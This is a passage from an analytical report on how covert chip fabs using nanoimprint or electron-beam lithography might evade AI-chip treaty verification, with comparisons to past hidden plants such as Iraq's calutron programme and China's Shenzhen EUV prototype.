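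Power may be the best way to tell the two uses apart. A few watts of EUV can be enough for inspection, but the small fab needs about 100 watts at a conventional scanner. An order for a solid-state drive laser of around 9 kilowatts would be harder to explain as inspection equipment than one for Langdao's 1-kilowatt type. This distinction would fail if the fab used many weak sources or a scanner with fewer mirrors. An agency would then have to look for the scanner's optics and moving stages.

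## Printing without EUV light: nanoimprint and electron beams

A verifier can look for an EUV scanner's mirrors because few companies can make them. Nanoimprint, which stamps the pattern into resist, and electron-beam writing, which draws it, need neither these mirrors nor a powerful light source. Both can make lines about as fine as an EUV scanner's. In August 2025 Chinese developers announced an advanced machine of each kind. But nanoimprint still leaves too many defects for large processors, and electron-beam writing is extremely slow.

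### How nanoimprint prints a layer

The template is a quartz plate with the pattern cut into it at its final size. The Japanese camera and equipment maker Canon has the most developed version of the process, which Koch and Patel (2025), in *Nanoimprint Lithography*, describe in detail:

1. An inkjet printer inside the machine puts droplets of liquid resist on one area of the wafer, 26 by 33 millimetres. It places more droplets where the pattern will need more resist.
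2. The machine bends the template so that its centre bulges by about 10 micrometres, then lowers it. The centre touches first and pushes the extra resist outwards.
3. The resist flows into the grooves of the template, while the machine nudges the template sideways to line it up with the layers below.
4. A flash of ultraviolet light shines through the quartz and hardens the resist.
5. The machine lifts the template and moves to the next area.

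Each cycle takes about 1.3 seconds, and a wafer needs up to 100 cycles. With another 10 per cent of that time for loading and measuring, one station can print 25 wafers an hour. Canon groups four stations to reach 100 wafers an hour, a little under half the rate of ASML's current EUV machine.

In nanoimprint, the pattern can only be as fine as the template. The wavelength of the ultraviolet light doesn't limit it, because the light only hardens the resist. A thin film of resist stays at the bottom of each groove, and the fab has to etch it away. The later steps are the same as after an EUV exposure, so a fab could swap one method for the other without redesigning the rest of the line.

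### Defects, worn templates and alignment

Because the template touches the wafer, a stray particle can spoil the pattern or break the template. The best recent defect figures come from Canon's own American subsidiary. Resnick (2026), in *Metrology Requirements for Nanoimprint Lithography*, reports five months of tests on lines 20 to 30 nanometres wide, with never more than 0.03 random defects per square centimetre. Resnick considers this steady enough to mass-produce 3D NAND, a type of flash memory.

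Flash memory has spare cells that can replace faulty ones, but a large processor tolerates fewer defects. In the simple yield model used for the reference fabs, 0.03 defects per square centimetre on one layer would leave 77 per cent of 858-square-millimetre chips free of defects from that layer. If nanoimprint replaced all 14 EUV layers, under 3 per cent of the chips would be usable, or one or two per wafer. Making a million chips a year would then require about 50,000 wafers a month, so a programme planned around the small reference fab would need the large one.

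This estimate assumes that every defect ruins a chip and that every day is as bad as the worst day in the test. It also leaves out defects from all the other steps, which would ruin more chips.

The programme could improve its yield by making smaller chips and joining them together. About 306 chips of 200 square millimetres fit on a wafer, and at the same defect rate 43 per cent of them would survive 14 layers. Those chips would contain as much silicon as 31 of the largest chips. Making a million processors a year would then take about 2,700 wafers a month, if few chips were lost in joining them.

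Sources disagree on how long a template lasts. Koch and Patel, citing customers who have tried the machine, report about 50 wafers, while Canon claims more than ten times as many. Resnick gives 80 lots, or 2,000 wafers at the usual 25 per lot. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of a usable template. Resnick appears to count a template as usable until it adds 0.1 defects per square centimetre, but a template with that defect rate would ruin more than half of the largest chips on every layer it printed. A photomask, by comparison, lasts well over 100,000 wafers.

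Because templates wear out, chipmakers don't print wafers with the original. An electron-beam machine writes one master template, a nanoimprint machine copies it, and the copies are used to make the working templates that touch wafers. Canon aims for its copying machine to make four templates an hour. At 50 wafers per template, the small reference fab would use up 560 templates a month, which one machine running at Canon's target rate could make in about six days.

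Checking them would be much harder. Resnick notes that electron-beam inspection sees fine enough detail but is too slow, while optical inspection is fast enough but can't resolve the smallest features. Koch and Patel estimate that it would take four inspection machines to keep up with each four-station machine. A secret programme could skip most inspections and test the finished chips instead, but it would throw away more wafers.

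Alignment between layers is also less accurate than with EUV. Canon's machine measures alignment through the transparent template during each press, bends the template with 16 small actuators and corrects finer distortions by warming parts of it with a laser. Canon promises errors of 4 nanometres or less on the machine's product page, *FPA-1200NZ2C*. Resnick shows a best result of about 2.2 nanometres, apparently measured in 2021. Shudo, Torii and colleagues (2024), in *Nanoimprint performance improvements for high volume semiconductor device manufacturing*, calculate that critical layers of 14-nanometre working memory can tolerate errors of at most 2.1 to 2.8 nanometres. Canon's best wafers would therefore be accurate enough for such memory, but Koch and Patel judge that errors in practice are still about four times too large for the most demanding chips.

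### Canon's machine and its customers

Canon specifies a minimum line width of 14 nanometres and compares this to the 5-nanometre generation of chips. A two-station version is 2.7 metres wide, 6.6 metres long and 2.8 metres high, roughly half the length of an ASML EUV machine. Canon doesn't state the machine's power consumption but says the process uses about 90 per cent less electricity than conventional equipment. From this, Koch and Patel infer a power draw of about 100 kilowatts. They also estimate that a four-station machine costs about a tenth as much as an EUV scanner.

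Few chipmakers have adopted nanoimprint. Canon (2017) announced that it had supplied a machine to a Toshiba Memory plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, and called this significant progress towards mass production. In 2024, it shipped one to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a research consortium that makes prototypes (Canon, 2024). The Toshiba machine was probably for joint development, since *China's Prinano delivers first domestic nanoimprint litho tool* (van Gerven, 2025) dates Canon's first sale to 2024.

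Toshiba Memory, now called Kioxia, and the American memory maker Micron have both tried nanoimprint. According to Koch and Patel, both complain in conference talks about defects and the cost and lifespan of templates. SPIE's *Nanoimprint lithography coming into its own* is somewhat more positive. It quotes a Micron speaker as saying that alignment was already good enough for the tightest patterns, though defect levels still needed checking. Both companies would benefit from a cheap alternative to EUV, so their reluctance to use nanoimprint in production is good evidence that it isn't ready.

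No company had publicly reported a working advanced processor made with nanoimprint by December 2026. The closest result is a template with 10-nanometre lines, announced by DNP (2025), a Japanese printing company that makes templates for Canon's process. DNP considers the lines fine enough for the 1.4-nanometre generation. It plans to mass-produce the template from 2027 for customers without EUV, and expects it to replace only part of the EUV process. JSAP's *NGL2026 Program Oral* (2026), a Japanese conference programme, lists work by Canon and a national research institute, still at the development stage, on fitting nanoimprint into a process with lines between 10 and 20 nanometres wide.

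### Prinano's machines in China

Prinano, founded in Hangzhou in 2017, is the second company in the world to sell a nanoimprint machine for making chips. Its PL-SR presses one area of the wafer at a time, as Canon's machine does. Prinano delivered the first PL-SR to an unnamed Chinese maker of specialty chips in August 2025, according to TrendForce's *China's Prinano Delivers First Homegrown Nanoimprint Lithography Machine, Challenging Canon* (2025). Prinano claims a line width below 10 nanometres, finer than Canon's 14. The trade site EEFocus reports only that the machine has achieved initial process development below 20 nanometres.

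Printing narrow lines is easier than aligning one layer with another, because line width depends mostly on the template. Prinano has not disclosed how accurately its PL-SR machine aligns layers. Tom's Hardware's *China-based firm delivers its first chipmaking tool that stamps nanoscale processor designs* gives a guess of 1 to 10 nanometres for the alignment error, and an expected throughput of tens of wafers an hour for this kind of machine. Prinano has tested the PL-SR for memory, tiny displays, optical chips and packaging, but has not listed processors among the tested uses.

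A second machine, the PL-AS, presses a whole wafer at once. It is faster, but its alignment can be tuned only to somewhere under 100 nanometres, according to TrendForce, which adds that Prinano does not intend to compete in AI chips. In June 2026 Prinano said it had worked with Shenzhen Litra Technology to make optical chips on 200-millimetre wafers at a tenth of the usual cost. Liu (2026), in *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV*, notes that volumes and yields remain open to debate. Huxiu's *深圳光芯片公司接收国产纳米压印设备 单片成本仅为DUV十分之一* (2026), a Chinese commentary, explains that optical chips are a good fit because nanoimprint suits products with fewer than about ten aligned layers, and because nobody can yet predict when a template will wear out. An AI processor, by contrast, has more than 80 printed layers.

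The Prinano sales matter to a verifier mainly because Prinano's machines are harder to track than Canon's. A state could buy them from a company in its own territory. TrendForce reports that Canon is not allowed to export its machines to China, and Canon could tell a treaty body where each one went. However, Koch and Patel warn that Japan's rules do not stop a buyer in another country from re-exporting one.

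### How an electron beam draws a pattern

An electron-beam writer looks and works much like an electron microscope. A gun at the top of a column fires electrons downwards, and magnetic coils focus them to a spot a few nanometres across. The machine steers the spot over the resist and switches it on and off according to a computer file, so it needs no mask. Scattering in the resist and the width of the beam limit how fine the pattern can be. The electrons' wavelength does not, because at 100,000 volts it is only about 0.004 nanometres.

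The writer is slow because the resist needs a certain electric charge on every square centimetre, and a fine beam carries little charge per second. The time for one layer is

t = D × f × A / I

where D is the dose the resist needs, f is the share of the wafer that the beam has to expose, A is the wafer's area and I is the beam current. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of 707 square centimetres. With a dose of 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre over half the area, the total charge is 0.0106 coulombs. A 10-nanoampere beam would take about 1.06 million seconds to deliver it, or 12 days. A machine with many beams that carry 1 microampere between them would take about three hours.

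The table shows how many such machines the reference fabs would need to replace 14 EUV layers if they ran nonstop.

| Total current | Time per layer | Small fab (35 exposures an hour) | Large fab (960 an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nanoamperes | 12 days | about 10,000 machines | about 280,000 |
| 1 microampere | 3 hours | about 100 | about 2,800 |

Simply raising the current doesn't work, because electrons repel one another and the spot spreads. A more sensitive resist needs a lower dose, but random variation in the number of electrons then becomes a larger problem. At 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre, a square of 10 by 10 nanometres receives about 190 electrons, and that number varies randomly by around 7 per cent. At a tenth of the dose, the square would receive 19 electrons and the variation would be 23 per cent, so edges would become ragged and some small features might not print.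 For the finest lines, Resnick recommends resists that need higher doses. With a resist that needed 300 microcoulombs per square centimetre, the three-hour layer would take more than a day.

Moving the wafer and handling the data add more delay. A research machine at Shanghai Jiao Tong University writes in squares of 1 by 1 millimetre, and a 300-millimetre wafer has about 70,000 of them. If each move took a fifth of a second, the moves would add about four hours to each layer. That is little compared with a 12-day write, but it would more than double a three-hour one. Drawing one layer on a 5-nanometre grid requires setting about 2.8 quadrillion points, so a fast machine needs a large computer to supply the data.

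### Xizhi and machines with many beams

The best-known Chinese electron-beam writer is Xizhi, which Zhejiang University developed in Hangzhou. eHangzhou's *China unveils first homegrown electron beam lithography machine* (2025) reports that it draws lines 8 nanometres wide with an accuracy of 0.6 nanometres and looks like a large steel cabinet. China Daily describes it as a 100-kilovolt machine, already on sale, for quantum chips and advanced semiconductors. Neither source specifies whether the 0.6 nanometres refers to placing the beam or to aligning one layer with another, which is usually harder.

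Wccftech's *China Reportedly Develops Lithography Machine, Not Comparable to ASML's High-NA EUV* reports that Xizhi writes point by point and can take hours. That is plausible for a small experimental chip, but a full wafer would take far longer if its beam current is around 10 nanoamperes.

Chinese researchers could already draw features about as small as Xizhi can. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Electron Beam Direct Write Lithography System (EBL)* lists an imported writer that also reaches 8 nanometres, and Tongji University's *Electron beam lithography* lists the same model, made by the German company Raith. Xizhi does give researchers a new source for these machines. TrendForce reports that export controls had stopped leading Chinese institutes from buying imported ones, and that several were discussing purchases of Xizhi.

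Machines with many beams are much closer to a useful speed, but most are designed to write masks. IMS Nanofabrication of Austria builds a mask writer that splits one broad beam into 262,144 small ones and delivers up to about 1 microampere in total, like the faster machine in the table. A mask only has to be written once and can then print thousands of wafers, so slow writing is acceptable. Semiconductor Engineering's *eBeam Initiative At SPIE ALP 2026* (2026) describes how multi-beam writers and faster processors now allow masks made entirely of curved shapes, which were once too slow to write.

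Mapper Lithography, a Dutch company, made the most ambitious attempt to write directly on wafers. Its last machine had some 65,000 beams and was designed to write about one wafer an hour. If it had worked at that speed, the small reference fab would have needed only about 35 writers. Mapper went bankrupt in late 2018, and ASML acquired its patents and hired many of its engineers. Mapper's failure shows that the commercial case was weak, which would matter less to a state, but also that a well-funded team could not make the machine reliable enough in nearly 20 years.

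### Why nanoimprint depends on electron beams

An electron beam that is far too slow for writing wafers can be fast enough for writing templates. A template covers 8.6 square centimetres, about an eightieth of a wafer. At the same dose, the 10-nanoampere beam would need about three and a half hours to write a template, compared with 12 days for a wafer. Even if the finest lines needed ten times the dose, the machine could write masters for all 14 layers in three weeks. Copies of those masters could then print every wafer the fab made.

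In principle, then, one university writer could support a secret nanoimprint fab, and Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tongji both list making templates as a use for their writers. The difficulty is precision, because Shanghai Jiao Tong's machine joins its 1-millimetre squares with errors of up to 12 nanometres, and a template would contain more than 850 of those squares. A 12-nanometre error could cut a 14-nanometre line almost in two. Resnick reports that an older IMS multi-beam writer can place features on a template to within about 1 nanometre.

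A nanoimprint template must also be written at the full size of the chip's pattern, whereas a scanner shrinks its mask's pattern by a factor of four. The smallest features on today's most advanced masks are therefore about 40 nanometres wide, while a template for the critical layers of an advanced chip needs features of about 20. Koch and Patel expect that only the best multi-beam writers will be good enough. A verifier worried about nanoimprint would have reason to track these machines, which come mainly from IMS and from NuFlare in Japan. Like ASML's scanners, they are large, expensive and sold by very few companies. But the programme would need only one or two, and a legitimate mask shop could write a few secret templates between its ordinary orders.

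### Using either method for only a few layers

A fab could print different critical layers in different ways. Much of an advanced chip begins as long parallel lines, which immersion scanners can print by multi-patterning. The fab then cuts the lines into separate pieces with another exposure. The cuts are small and need precise placement, so engineers have considered nanoimprint and electron beams for making them. Yamakawa, Ifuku and colleagues (2024) tried Canon's nanoimprint process on cut layers and on some of the metal wiring.

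This greatly reduces the time electron beams need to write a layer. If the cuts take up 5 per cent of the wafer instead of 50, a 1-microampere machine can write a layer in about 18 minutes. If each wafer has five such layers, the small reference fab would need four writers running nonstop, and the large one about 100.

Printing fewer layers with nanoimprint raises the yield, because each layer can add defects that spoil a chip. At 0.03 defects per square centimetre per layer, 28 per cent of the largest chips would survive five nanoimprint layers and 60 per cent would survive two, which even a company might tolerate.

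In both cases the fab would still need immersion scanners to print the lines. It could get them from Chinese makers or use some of the many ASML machines already in China. An inspector who found only immersion scanners might conclude that the fab was limited to multi-patterning and underestimate its output and quality.

### What an outsider would see

The next table compares the equipment needed to replace 14 EUV layers, or to write five cut layers, with every machine running nonstop. It assumes that a nanoimprint station needs 25 square metres of cleanroom and an electron-beam writer 20, including access space. It also assumes that the writer uses 30 kilowatts of electricity, including its pumps and computers.

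| | Small fab | Large fab |
|---|---|---|
| Nanoimprint, 14 layers | 2 stations, 50 m², 0.05 MW | 38 stations, about 1,000 m², 1 MW |
| 1-microampere writers, 14 layers | 100 writers, 2,000 m², 3 MW | 2,800 writers, 57,000 m², 85 MW |
| 1-microampere writers, 5 cut layers | 4 writers, 80 m², 0.1 MW | 100 writers, 2,000 m², 3 MW |

Spares would roughly double these numbers.

From outside, a nanoimprint fab would look like any other fab. At the large size, replacing ten EUV scanners would save a few megawatts out of 190, and the machines would take up about the same floor space. At the small size, the saving would be a few hundred kilowatts. A secret programme would benefit more from being able to use an existing building. EUV machines usually go into new, taller buildings, but a nanoimprint machine less than 3 metres high could fit in an older cleanroom, so satellites would have no construction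 to photograph.

The extra production needed to make up for poor yield would be harder to conceal than the machine. If all 14 layers used nanoimprint at the defect rate Resnick shows, and the programme insisted on the largest chips, it would need about 25 times as many wafers as the small reference fab. Power, water, exhaust and staff would rise with the number of wafers. Published defect rates are therefore a better guide to how visible a nanoimprint fab would be than the size or power of the machines.

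Templates would leave a trail among suppliers. If each lasted 50 wafers, the small fab would use around 6,700 a year and the large one about 168,000, whereas a fab with an ordinary scanner can use the same mask for years. Mask shops buy the same quartz blanks for DUV masks, so the small fab's orders might not stand out, but the large fab's probably would. If templates lasted 2,000 wafers, as Resnick reports, the small fab would need only about 170 a year and this trail would almost disappear.

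Writing all 14 layers with electron beams might take 200 writers in the small fab, including spares. They would fill 4,000 square metres and draw 6 megawatts, adding at least 50 per cent to the fab's cleanroom area and 30 to 60 per cent to its electricity use. The fab would still be well within the normal range for a chip plant, and a satellite analyst could not tell what the extra space was for. The large fab would more than double in size, and no state would have much reason to build it.

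The purchases would be easier to notice than the building. A university typically buys one electron-beam writer and a mask shop buys a handful, so an order for 200, or for 200 sets of electron guns and high-voltage supplies, would have no ordinary explanation. The programme could divide the orders among many front companies, but the engineers who assembled and serviced the machines would still know. If the programme needed only four to eight writers, for the cut layers, the purchases would be a weak clue, because a large mask shop could plausibly own as many.

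An inspector inside the fab might have trouble recognizing either method. Wasil and colleagues' proposal to judge a fab from its ASML machines would fail, because neither method uses them. A row of electron-beam printers in steel cabinets could also pass for the electron microscopes that fabs use to check their wafers. The inspector would have to look at the wafers going in and out. If they arrive coated with fresh resist and are then sent to be developed, the machine is printing them.

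### Fabs smaller than the small reference fab

One EUV scanner can print far more wafers than a tiny fab could use, so a slow machine suits such a fab better. The table gives the maximum output of a single machine of each kind running nonstop, and the number of working large chips this would produce at two of the yields used for the reference fabs.

| One machine | Wafers a month | Chips a year, 45 good per wafer | Chips a year, 12 good per wafer |
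|---|---|---|---|
| 10-nanoampere writer, 14 layers | 0.2 | about 95 | about 25 |
| 1-microampere writer, 14 layers | 18 | 9,500 | 2,500 |
| 1-microampere writer, 5 cut layers | 500 | 270,000 | 71,000 |
| Nanoimprint station, 14 layers | 1,300 | 700,000 | 190,000 |

The nanoimprint figures are far too high for today's process. At the defect rate Resnick shows, the station's 1,300 wafers a month would give about 25,000 of the largest chips a year.

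A fab with a single 1-microampere writer would lack most of the usual signs. Its 212 wafers a year would need about 2.5 million litres of water, which the small reference fab would use in one to three days. At TSMC's rate, its treated exhaust would contain about 2.5 kilograms of fluorinated gas. It would draw perhaps 1 to 3 megawatts, almost all for air filtering and idle machines, which is ordinary for a university laboratory. It would still need at least one of each essential machine for etching, deposition, implanting and cleaning, so it could hardly be smaller than 1,000 to 2,000 square metres. But research cleanrooms of that size already exist, and a state could put the fab inside one.

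Even an output of 2,500 chips a year would far exceed the 16 H100s that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow outside monitored sites, though it is a tiny fraction of Huawei's target for 2026. Such a fab could probably run for some years without undermining a limit meant to stop very large training runs, but it would undermine a near-total ban.

The yields in the table are also optimistic for such a small fab. Engineers raise yield by running thousands of wafers, finding what went wrong and adjusting the process. With only 18 wafers a month, each spending almost two days in the writer and months in the rest of the line, they would learn slowly. If only one chip in 60 worked, the fab would make about 200 working chips a year. A state could avoid this problem by developing the process openly at a commercial plant and copying it at the secret fab, but the commercial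 plant's staff and records would then link the two.

The version with five cut layers is more worrying. It would add one immersion scanner to the single writer and could make tens of thousands of chips a year, even at the lower yield and with the writer idle half the time. Its output of 250 to 500 wafers a month would be an eighth to a quarter of the small reference fab's, though the same ratio would not apply to floor space. The scanner would also have to place its lines within a few nanometres, and the writer would have to align to them with the same accuracy. No one has publicly demonstrated that combination on a complete AI processor.

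Shrinking the wafers too much would rule out big AI processors. Minimal Fab, a Japanese system for making small batches of simple chips, uses wafers 12.5 millimetres across and cabinet-sized machines that need no cleanroom. Such a line could fit in a large office, but the largest square chip that fits on its wafers has less than a tenth the area of a big AI processor. Wafers of 200 millimetres are more realistic for a hidden fab. They hold about 21 of the largest chips, many older Chinese plants already use them, and the electron-beam writers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tongji accept them.

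## How hidden plants have been found or missed

No outsider has publicly caught a state running a secret fab with unconventional lithography, so no known case directly tests the engineering estimates. The nearest cases in chipmaking are an EUV machine that China secretly built in Shenzhen and a group of new fabs whose links to Huawei took years to establish. Uranium enrichment has a longer record of hidden plants, including a huge one in Iraq that foreign analysts saw but misidentified. In each case outsiders learned little from the buildings alone and relied on insiders, company records or purchases to work out what went on inside.

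### The EUV machine in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* revealed China's EUV machine in December 2025, relying mainly on two people who knew the project. By their account, a team of former ASML engineers had finished the machine in early 2025, most of a year before the public heard of it. It was producing EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government programme behind it was six years old by then and involved thousands of engineers, with Huawei coordinating the companies and research institutes.

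ASML's most advanced machine is about the size of a school bus. The Shenzhen team tried and failed to match that size, then built a machine many times larger to get more power. It fills almost a whole factory floor. Its size would hardly have helped a satellite analyst, since Shenzhen is full of factories. Nobody has published the machine's electricity use, but even five times that of an ASML machine would be only about 6 megawatts, which is ordinary for a large factory. This fits the estimate that even a clumsy plasma source adds little that is visible from outside.

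Much of the secrecy concerned staff, but insiders still talked to reporters. One ASML veteran received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, then recognised former colleagues at the site who were also using aliases. Huawei kept its teams apart so that few employees knew about the whole project, and staff on its semiconductor teams often slept at work during the week.

There were public clues before that. Chinese policy documents listed bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) for semiconductor experts working abroad. In March 2025 the Changchun optics institute, which helped get the machine working, advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. Recruiters from Huawei had been approaching ASML employees in the Netherlands since at least 2020. An analyst could have concluded from these clues that China was working hard on EUV, but could not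 have told that a machine existed or where it was. ASML's chief executive said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology, when the prototype was already finished. His forecast may still be right for production. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, and in August 2026 James still described a prototype that had made no chips.

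Reuters' sources were anonymous, but more than one person confirmed the false identities. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). Foreign intelligence services may have known about the machine long before either date. A prototype is easier to hide than a fab because it can work for months without a steady flow of wafers, gases and chemicals.

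### Fabs in plain sight with unclear owners

The new fabs in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen, were visible from the start. Construction began in 2022, and rumours that Huawei was involved in five chip plants began in 2023, according to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*. The Financial Times later published a detailed account with satellite images dating up to April 2025. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China* describes three sites in the same distinctive style and says the newspaper also relied on several people familiar with the matter and on visits near the sites. The images showed how fast the buildings had gone up, but linking them to Huawei required other evidence and took about three years.

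Even then, the newspaper may have named the wrong operator for one of them. DigiTimes reports that the facility the newspaper identified as Huawei's probably belonged to a firm called SWX. The same article cites an analysis of satellite images by The Elec, a Korean trade publication, which suggests that SWX runs three fabs. One reportedly uses only Chinese tools from SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed toolmaker. If so, foreign suppliers' sales records would not include that fab's equipment.

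Company records were incomplete and could mislead. Sinocities' *China's chip cities* notes that the Chinese company registry lists SiCarrier as wholly owned by an investment company of the city of Shenzhen. But the US Department of Commerce lists "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" as one of SiCarrier's aliases. A verifier who checked only the registry would have found the city's investment but no connection to Huawei.

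Equipment purchases left much more evidence. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) estimated that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* later put Huawei's purchases at more than $9 billion. A small secret fab would be harder to find this way. If equipment for 50,000 wafers a month costs around $20 billion, the small reference fab might need about $1 billion worth, allowing for the need to buy whole machines. A company that already spends $7 billion a year could fairly easily hide an order of that size among its other purchases.

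Patel and colleagues also describe two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge with an automatic overhead track that can carry wafers between them. One building is on a US list of restricted customers because it works on advanced chips. The other officially runs only older processes, so it can import many tools that its neighbour can't. In practice the two could operate as one fab. The same arrangement seems possible at Pengjin, an unlisted start-up that is building its cleanroom across the street from a listed maker of advanced chips.

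SemiAnalysis, which published the work, argues for tighter export controls, and it infers rather than shows that wafers cross the SMIC bridge. But the bridge matters to a verifier whatever moves along it, because an inspector allowed into only one building might find nothing unusual while the lithography happened next door under another company's name. Inspection rights would have to cover every building that shares wafers, staff or pipes with a declared fab. Patel and colleagues recommend assuming that once a tool has entered the country it can end up in any fab, because a buyer can take delivery at a warehouse and move the tool later.

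### Iraq's giant magnets

Iraq's uranium enrichment programme is the best example of analysts misreading an unusual technology. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent uranium-235, the form that a bomb needs, and enrichment raises that share. During the Second World War, the United States enriched uranium partly with calutrons, machines that send a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 atoms more sharply, so they land in a separate collector. Experts later considered the method unpromising. Iraq began working on it in 1982, and inspectors uncovered the programme only in 1991, after the Gulf War.

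The main plant was at Tarmiya, 45 kilometres north of Baghdad. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), describe it from their experience as inspectors. Its largest building measured about 80 by 120 metres, within the size range of the small reference fab. But the site had a 175-megawatt substation, almost enough for the large reference fab, and around 130 one-megawatt transformers stood in two buildings beside the main hall. Cables ran underground. The site had no rings of fences or air defences to mark it as important, because the surrounding area was a military exclusion zone.

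Analysts noticed Tarmiya during the war but thought it might be a missile factory or a centrifuge plant. An American aircraft diverted from another mission then happened to hit the main building, and reconnaissance showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. Bombers later destroyed the site and an identical one at Ash Sharqat, although nobody outside Iraq seems to have known what either site was for. The first UN inspectors ruled out both guesses. An Iraqi who fled the country during their visit provided the explanation. He claimed to have worked as an electrical engineer on a huge calutron project.

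In June 1991 inspectors arrived without notice at an Iraqi military compound and saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. The inspectors drove round and photographed the magnet parts on board while Iraqi guards shot at them. Under pressure from the UN, Iraq then declared its enrichment programmes.

Foreign analysts missed the programme for several reasons. They judged calutrons by their wartime performance and did not allow for modern electronics, which Iraq used to make the machines more reliable and keep them running for longer. Purchases were also hard to monitor, because any research laboratory could buy the vacuum equipment, machine tools and electronics. Iraq's state electricity company ordered the iron for the magnets from a European foundry. It requested a rough shape that would not arouse suspicion, and Iraqi factories did the final machining. *EMIS Procurement*, a case study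 of Iraq's purchasing, calls the strategy highly successful at advancing the programme while keeping it secret.

Regular inspections didn't help either. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were visiting two research reactors at Tuwaitha while Iraq developed calutrons elsewhere on the site. The agency's agreement with Iraq covered declared nuclear material, so inspectors had no routine reason to enter the other buildings.

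How much this mistake mattered depends on how close Iraq was to a bomb. The Los Angeles Times' *If Iraq Can Go Nuclear, Any Third-Rate Power Can* (1991) cited a belief among experts that Iraq would have tested one before the end of 1991. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material. Tarmiya's output supports Davis and Kay's estimate. Its main hall was designed for 70 separators, but only eight were running when the war began. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq’s Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* gives the plant's declared production as 685 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 3 per cent. At full capacity, though, the plant could have made enough material for one or two bombs a year.

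The case shows that analysts can fail to identify a plant even when it has a large power supply. Tarmiya's substation could deliver almost as much power as a large fab uses, and the main building was fairly small, but analysts still did not find the right explanation. The case is also a reason to keep a lithography method on a watch list after companies have rejected it. Writing chips with electron beams looks about as unpromising today as calutrons did in 1985, because both are slow and need many machines to make up for it.

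### From diffusion to centrifuges

A more efficient technology can remove most of the physical evidence. For much of the Cold War, the main industrial method of enriching uranium was gaseous diffusion, which pumps it as a gas through thousands of porous barriers. The first large American plant, K-25 in Tennessee, covered about 18 hectares. Centrifuges, which separate the gas by spinning it in fast, narrow rotors, typically use around 50 kilowatt-hours per unit of enrichment work, compared with around 2,500 for diffusion.

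Producing the highly enriched uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 separative work units. Doing that over a year would use an average of 1.4 megawatts by diffusion, or about 30 kilowatts by centrifuge, which is as much as a few dozen homes use. A real diffusion plant would use much more, because it needs thousands of stages no matter how little it produces. Davis and Kay consider even 1,000 or more centrifuges relatively easy to conceal.

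A state may choose a technology partly for how visible it is. Iraq rejected gaseous diffusion in part because officials expected the purchases to attract attention. It pursued centrifuges alongside the calutrons, and the centrifuge purchases were distinctive. Iraq bought 300 tons of aluminium tubing for the outer casings, special steel for the rotors, and machines with fittings that had hardly any other use. Many of these items were already under export control, but Iraq got them from companies in several Western countries, often through intermediaries. Inspectors learned the scale of the buying only after the war.

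A new lithography method could not shrink a chip fab the way centrifuges shrank enrichment plants. Enrichment uses nearly all of an enrichment plant's electricity, so a fifty-fold saving there shrinks the whole site. Lithography accounts for only about a tenth of a fab's electricity and floor space, so most of the site would stay the same under any printing method. The closest equivalent to the centrifuge is a method slow enough to suit a very small fab, such as a single multi-beam writer, but it would produce few chips.

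### Who found the secret sites

Baker examined four states in which the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, inspectors learned of the sites mainly or entirely through tips from intelligence agencies. Iran disclosed one enrichment plant itself, reportedly only after realising Western agencies had found it. Baker treats Iraq as the exception, because the UN gave inspectors unusual powers there after the war. Yet Davis and Kay recount that those inspectors, too, worked from target lists based on information from agents and aerial images. The IAEA's routine procedures did not play the main part in any of the four states.

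The sample covers only four states and can include only sites that somebody eventually found. Almost all the cases arose under the older type of inspection agreement, which covered declared facilities and was not meant to detect secret ones. Baker's finding is therefore better evidence of how outsiders get their first lead than of how well a stronger inspection system would do.

Routine inspections are still useful. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a large quantity of nuclear material from a facility under full IAEA inspection, which suggests that inspections push cheating into undeclared sites. Early inspections in North Korea also revealed that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted. Regular checks at declared fabs might likewise force a government that wanted secret chips to pay for a separate fab.

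A tip is of limited use unless inspectors have the right to follow it up. After Iraq, the IAEA negotiated an additional agreement that many states have since accepted. It requires states to declare related activities, such as making centrifuges, and lets inspectors visit almost any location at 24 hours' notice, with some conditions. Inspectors used these rights in Iran to take samples at three suspected sites, and found man-made uranium particles at all three.

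### Where fabs differ from enrichment plants

Those particles have no good equivalent in chipmaking. A speck of enriched uranium at an undeclared site is strong evidence of a violation, and inspectors can collect it with a cloth months after the equipment has gone. Baker sees no obvious counterpart for AI. Fabs release fluorinated gases and chemical waste, but this includes legal fabs that make chips for washing machines. A sample could at best confirm that a building was a fab, and inspectors would still have to establish which chips it made and how it printed them.

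In other ways a secret fab is more exposed than a secret enrichment plant. A government can enrich enough uranium for a few bombs, shut the plant and store the material for decades. Chips lose value as better ones appear, so a fab has to keep running to be worth having. Each month it needs gases, resist, wafers and spare parts, and each delivery involves people who might reveal the fab.

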